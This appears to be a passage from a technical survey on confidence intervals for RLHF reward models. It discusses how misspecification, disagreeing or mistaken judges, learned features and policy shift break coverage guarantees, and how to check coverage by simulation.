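Instead of setting β by hand, one can calibrate uncertainty on held-out data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates its reward intervals on examples from the same distribution as the training data and uses half the interval's length as the uncertainty of a response. The paper aims for the stated coverage on each response, because average coverage is a much weaker guarantee. A method can achieve 90% average coverage if its intervals always contain the true reward for common responses and always miss it for the unusual 10%. If training then moves the policy towards those unusual responses, coverage on its outputs could fall to zero while the calibration result stays the same.

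## Checking whether the assumptions hold

The bounds in the earlier sections depend on seven assumptions, and preference data alone rarely show whether all of them hold. The table lists what goes wrong when each one fails.

| Assumption | What fails without it | Warning sign | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realizability | The width leaves out part of the error | On pairs judged many times, vote shares differ from the fitted probabilities | Use richer features, or add an allowance for the mismatch |
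| Bounded norm | The radius is too small and, for comparisons, γ is too large | The fitted weights reach the stated limit | Justify a larger limit from outside the data |
| Bradley–Terry labels | The fit settles on something other than the average reward | Judges agree with themselves more than with each other | Record who judged what, and fit groups separately |
| Independent noise (mean zero given the past) | The accumulated noise can exceed its bound | Standards drift, or someone has deleted or copied labels | Repeat old pairs, keep every label and count copies once |
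| Features fixed before the labels | Fitted noise looks like signal | The fit is much better on training labels than on new ones | Split the data |
| Training to the optimum | The proof does not cover the weights actually used | The gradient is not close to zero | Refit the last layer with a convex solver |
| Coverage | The interval is valid but too wide to use | Norms are large at the policy's outputs | Collect comparisons there |

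Poor data coverage is the least dangerous failure because it widens the interval, which shows that the estimate is uncertain. The other failures can leave a narrow interval that misses the true reward.

### When the reward is not quite linear

Suppose no linear function matches the true reward, so the fitted reward has a bias of 0.1 at some response, and the width there is 10/√n. The width equals the bias at n = 10,000 and is a tenth of it at n = 1,000,000. If the width is two standard errors, the interval contains the true reward 91% of the time at n = 1,000, 50% at n = 10,000 and practically never at n = 1,000,000.

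A mismatch of 0.01 between the grades and the best linear function can cause a bias of 0.1. Suppose there are 100 features, the data cover each axis equally, and every grade is 0.01 higher than the best linear function predicts. Least squares then overestimates each weight by 0.01. For a new response with all 100 features equal to 0.1, which has length 1, these errors add up to 0.1.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, analyse this amplification for numerical grades. Let the true reward be ⟨x, θ*⟩ + Δ(x), where Δ(x) is never larger than ε in either direction, and let Σ be the average of xₛxₛᵀ over the data. With the noise removed, the error of the least-squares prediction at x, compared with ⟨x, θ*⟩, is the average of Δ(xₛ)·xᵀΣ⁻¹xₛ. Its size is at most

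ε × average of |xᵀΣ⁻¹xₛ| ≤ ε√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

The square root is the coverage coefficient of x, so poor coverage amplifies approximation error as well as sampling error. The bound does not depend on the number of observations. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that choosing inputs to minimize the largest coverage coefficient brings it down to exactly √d, where d is the number of features. Even with ideal data collection, a mismatch of ε can therefore produce an error of about ε√d, which is 0.64 for a mismatch of 0.01 and 4,096 features.

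The same steps work for comparisons. A mismatch of ε in each reward changes a reward difference by up to 2ε and a preference probability by up to ε/2. Dividing by the smallest slope, γ, gives an error of at most (ε/(2γ))√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) in the estimated difference. This bound is larger when one option is strongly preferred, because γ is then smaller.

No method can avoid the amplification in general. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for about 780 million unit vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Suppose each vector represents a response, and one response has reward 1 while the rest have reward 0. A linear function can match all the rewards to within 0.2, yet results from Lattimore and colleagues imply that finding the good response takes about 390 million attempts on average, even without noise. On outputs like the training data, the mean squared error is only of order d/n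 + ε², with no factor of d multiplying ε², so an ordinary test set can miss the problem.

The same paper shows the standard optimistic algorithm failing in this way. In the first half of a run, the learner sees only the feature vectors (ε, 0) and (0, ε), and the mismatch reverses the sign of both rewards. The true weights are (½, −½), but the estimate approaches (−½, ½). In the second half, the learner repeatedly chooses between (2, 1), whose reward is ½, and (0, 0), whose reward is 0. It predicts −½ for the better option (the paper prints −1, which does not affect the argument). Once the width falls below ½, the learner picks the worse option in every remaining round.

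### Allowing for a known mismatch

A user who knows ε can easily correct the interval by widening it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove an interval whose radius includes an extra ε√n. In the earlier example with 101 grades, ε = 0.05 would raise the radius from 2.68 to about 3.18. The width along a well-covered feature then stops shrinking at about ε, as it should. An interval for the true reward needs another ε for the mismatch at the response itself.

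This radius grows with more data, so Zhang and colleagues discard observations at inputs that the data already cover well. They can bound the number of observations kept, however long the run, with an argument like the count version of the elliptical potential lemma. Their learner then finds the best action if ε is below roughly Δ/√d, where Δ is the gap in expected reward between the best action and the next best. Above that level, there are problems that no method can learn efficiently.

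ε is usually unknown. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) also widens its intervals by √d times a known limit on the mismatch, but offers no such correction when the limit is unknown. For regret, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) cites a 2020 algorithm by Foster and colleagues that does not need ε, although its regret still includes a term of order ε√d·T over T rounds. A learner can therefore adapt to an unknown mismatch and still be unable to report a valid interval. Pairs with many votes can give a lower bound on ε, but they can't rule out a larger mismatch on outputs nobody has judged.

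In *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show that √T regret is possible without a small uniform error if the mismatch at each action is at most a fixed fraction ρ of that action's shortfall from the best. The linear function must therefore be exactly right at the best action but can be far off at poor ones. The guarantee holds for ρ up to order 1/(d√(log T)) with the standard optimistic algorithm, and up to order 1/√d with one that eliminates actions in phases. This helps explain why wrong models can still lead to good choices, but it doesn't make the intervals at poor actions valid. The condition also looks doubtful for reward models, because the best outputs may be unlike anything the judges saw.

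### Mismatch on a new policy's outputs

Training a policy on the reward model changes which errors matter. Suppose one candidate reward function is off by 0.05 everywhere, and another is right on 99% of the training outputs but off by 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025, so they fit equally well under least squares. If the new policy produces only outputs from that 1%, the second function's error is ten times the first's.

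*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) uses this construction to prove that the squared error on new outputs can reach Cε² even with unlimited data. Here C is the largest ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. The paper's alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares candidate functions only on outputs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold of about 3ε. In the example, those outputs are the crucial 1%, where the second function clearly fits worse. The remaining error is of order ε², whatever C is. The method searches over pairs of functions, which would be hard with large networks.

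A developer who knows the new policy can instead reweight the old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model with importance weights, which give more influence to comparisons of responses that the new policy is more likely to produce. The error bound gets worse as the largest weight increases, so this approach works only while the old data resemble the new policy's outputs. According to the paper, the correction also does not guarantee convergence to an optimal policy.

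### Judges who disagree

Pooling judges with different preferences breaks the Bradley–Terry assumption even if each judge satisfies it. Suppose half the judges see a reward difference of +4 between two responses and half see −1. They choose the first response with probabilities of 98.2% and 26.9%, so the pooled share is 62.5%. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to that share gives a difference of 0.51, although the average difference is 1.5. If only 30% of judges see +4 and the rest see −1, even the sign is wrong, because the fitted difference is −0.07 and the average is +0.5. More comparisons shrink the confidence interval around the fitted difference, not the average.

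With one pair of responses, a Bradley–Terry model fits the votes perfectly even if the judges disagree, so the fit can't be used to detect the disagreement. With more responses, a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model, and the result depends on which pairs the developer collected. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses and two equally common types of judge. One type assigns the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average reward. The pooled fit ranks the second response highest when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks the first highest when the third makes up 4%, with the first two equally common in both cases. This happens even with unlimited data.

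They also estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. In 306 of them, changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the pooled ranking, and in 136 it could change the top choice.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that if the comparisons cover all pairs equally, the pooled fit ranks responses by Borda count, the probability that a random judge prefers a response to a random alternative. A strong preference can therefore count almost the same as a mild one. The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average reward if judges' deviations from the average are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response. In general, however, no method can recover even the ranking by average reward from comparisons that don't identify the judge.

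Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. They let each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that a user comparing two options at opposite ends of that range picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If every user supplies one comparison, then for any training method there is a population in which the best policy has about 2.5 times the average utility of the learned one. When preferences are sharp, the worst-case ratio for ordinary RLHF is at least about twice the best that any method can achieve, and with a KL constraint it can grow exponentially with the sharpness. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, achieves the best possible worst case, but it does not produce a reward score to put a confidence interval around.

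### Detecting and repairing disagreement

Asking the same judge twice can reveal disagreement between judges that single votes don't show. In the example with +4 and −1, a judge who answers independently each time picks the first response twice with probability 51.8%. If all judges were alike, the figure would be 39.1%. People who remember their first answer will look more consistent than this, so it is safer to combine each judge's answers on different pairs. Shirali and colleagues use two comparisons per person to estimate how much reward differences vary between people, then correct DPO approximately.

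An exact correction is possible when every type of judge labels each pair. Suppose one judge of each type in the example votes on the same pair, and the developer keeps only unanimous votes. Both judges choose the first response with probability 26.4% and the second with probability 1.3%, so the odds are e³. Dividing the exponent by the number of types gives 1.5, the correct average. However, the developer discards 72% of the votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent method that trains the policy directly must discard disagreements in this way.

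Fitting a separate reward model to each group avoids the waste. If all the group intervals hold at once, the error in the average score is at most the average of the groups' widths. A related problem is that people use a 0–100 grading scale differently. *PEBS* (2026) addresses this by calibrating each rater separately and pulling the estimates towards the group average.

A developer who doesn't know which judge gave each label can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of scores to each response and calculate r², the share of the total variation in scores that is explained by differences between responses. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method gave lower values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so a low r² is hard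 to interpret without a baseline.

Unlike a confidence width, this spread remains however many comparisons the developer collects. It can still be useful in training. When the second version scored responses by the bottom 1% of their distributions, it ranked a harmful response above a safe one on 13% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

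### Judges who make the same mistake

We can detect disagreement among judges from their votes, but we may not be able to detect a mistake they share. Suppose a polished answer contains a serious flaw. Judges who miss the flaw rate the answer 1 higher than a plain alternative, and judges who notice it rate the answer 2 lower. If 20% notice, the flawed answer wins 61% of comparisons and the fitted difference is +0.44. After 10,000 comparisons, a 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.48, far from the intended difference of −2. Taking the majority vote of three judges increases the error, because the flawed answer then wins 66% of comparisons.

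The votes would look the same whether 20% of judges overlooked a flaw or had different tastes. Repeating the questions can't settle which explanation is right either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using annotators' inconsistency to test whether labels express real preferences, but a judge who overlooks the same flaw every time is also consistent.

UK AISI suggests modelling such errors as partial observability, where the judge sees only some of the relevant facts, or as too little time for the task. It lists learning from judges who see only part of an output as an open problem. The learner can also lack information. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a reward that depends on a hidden state the learner must infer, such as a user's goal. Two conversations can end with the same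 message but differ in this state, so a reward model given only the latest message cannot represent both rewards. More comparisons shrink one part of their error bound towards zero, but not the part caused by inferring the state inaccurately.

In practice, a developer can check for mistaken judges with an audit, either by giving some outputs to people with more time and better tools or by planting known flaws and counting how many the ordinary judges miss. If the audit supports a limit on how far judged and intended reward differences can diverge, adding that limit to the width gives an interval for the intended difference. The audit has to include the trained policy's outputs because, as *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* points out, a feature that correlated with quality in the preference data may no longer do so in deployment.

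### Features learned from the labels

If the whole network is trained on the labels, the self-normalised bound is no longer guaranteed to hold. Its proof requires each input's features to be fixed before that input's label is observed, but training the whole network makes the features depend on the labels.

The effect is large even when the learner only selects features. Suppose 10,000 labels are fair coin flips, and a developer tries a million unrelated features, each equal to +1 or −1, and keeps the one that best predicts the labels. Each fitted weight has a standard error of 0.02, and the largest of the million will have a magnitude of about 0.1, so the usual 95% interval of ±0.04 excludes the true value of zero. Dividing δ by a million would repair the interval because the list of features is finite, but a network that learns its features has no such list.

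Latham and Moharrami allow features from a complicated network as long as it is frozen, and they warn that the maximum likelihood bound does not automatically extend to networks whose layers train together. The work by Miao and colleagues is easier to misread because their theoretical analysis assumes a fixed encoder, while their reward model learns its internal representation from the preference data.

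Sample splitting avoids this problem by training the features on one part of the comparisons and refitting the last layer on the rest. In the coin-flip example, the selected feature's weight on new labels would be close to zero, and the usual interval would contain zero about 95% of the time. Several conditions are easy to violate:

- Every choice that uses labels, including the layer, the penalty and when to stop training, must use only the first part.
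- All pairs from one judge's ranking must go into the same part, because they share the same noise.
- If collection runs in rounds, the last round can serve as the second part, provided that the developer chose all its pairs before seeing any of its labels.

Splitting the data in half makes the widths about √2 times as large. A developer can recover some accuracy by repeating the procedure with the halves swapped and averaging the two scores. If each interval has failure probability δ/2, the average of the two widths is a valid width for the averaged score.

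Realizability can still fail after the data are split, because features trained on the first half may omit something the judges care about, and the last layer cannot recover it.

### Counting how often the intervals are right

With human labels, nobody knows the true reward, so nobody can count how many intervals contain it. For this reason, the measurements in *RewardUQ* could not include such a count. A simulation can:

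1. Choose a known reward function, such as an existing reward model from a different family, and treat it as the truth.
2. Keep the real prompts and response pairs, but replace the human choices with simulated ones drawn from the Bradley–Terry model.
3. Run the whole procedure again, including feature training, tuning and any active selection of pairs.
4. Collect held-out responses like those in the training data, and separately train a policy against the refitted reward model and collect its outputs.
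5. For each response, check whether the interval for its advantage over a reference response contains the true advantage.
6. Repeat with new simulated labels, and report coverage separately for the two groups of outputs, together with the average width.

The separation in step 6 is essential because a pointwise 95% interval can contain the true reward at the stated rate for ordinary responses and still miss it almost every time for the highest-scoring response. The average width matters because an interval wide enough to contain every possible reward always passes the coverage check.

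A uniform bound needs a stricter test, which counts a refit as a failure if any of its intervals misses. All the intervals from one refit share the same estimated weights, so 10,000 responses do not provide 10,000 independent tests. With 200 refits and a true failure rate of 5%, there will usually be between 4 and 16 failures. Refitting a last layer 200 times takes little compute, but retraining a large network 200 times takes a lot, so a developer may have to run the full test on a smaller model.

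Shirali and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design. They relabelled the helpful-and-harmless dialogues with three types of simulated judge, which preferred long, short or medium-length text, and then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model. The ordinary reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in line with the known average reward, compared with 93.9% for one trained on labels that all three types agreed on. They measured ranking accuracy rather than testing intervals, but intervals would be straightforward to add.

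Changing one condition at a time helps find the cause of a failure. A known reward that is exactly linear in frozen features tests the radius and the code. If coverage is good in this test but falls when the known reward comes from another model, misspecification is the likely cause, especially if coverage gets worse as the number of comparisons grows. Failure only on the policy's outputs suggests that a pointwise bound was used after selection, or that the change of policy amplified a mismatch. The developer can then simulate judges with different rewards, treating the average reward as the truth, or judges who overlook a chosen flaw.

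A pass applies only to the rewards, judges and policies in the simulation. Stronger optimisation may produce outputs on which the intervals fail, and a known reward from a similar network may be easier to fit than human preferences. Even sixty refits without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%, and supporting a claim of δ = 0.0001 would take about 30,000 refits without a failure. The simulation also cannot show which flaws real judges miss, because the developer decides what the simulated judges can see.
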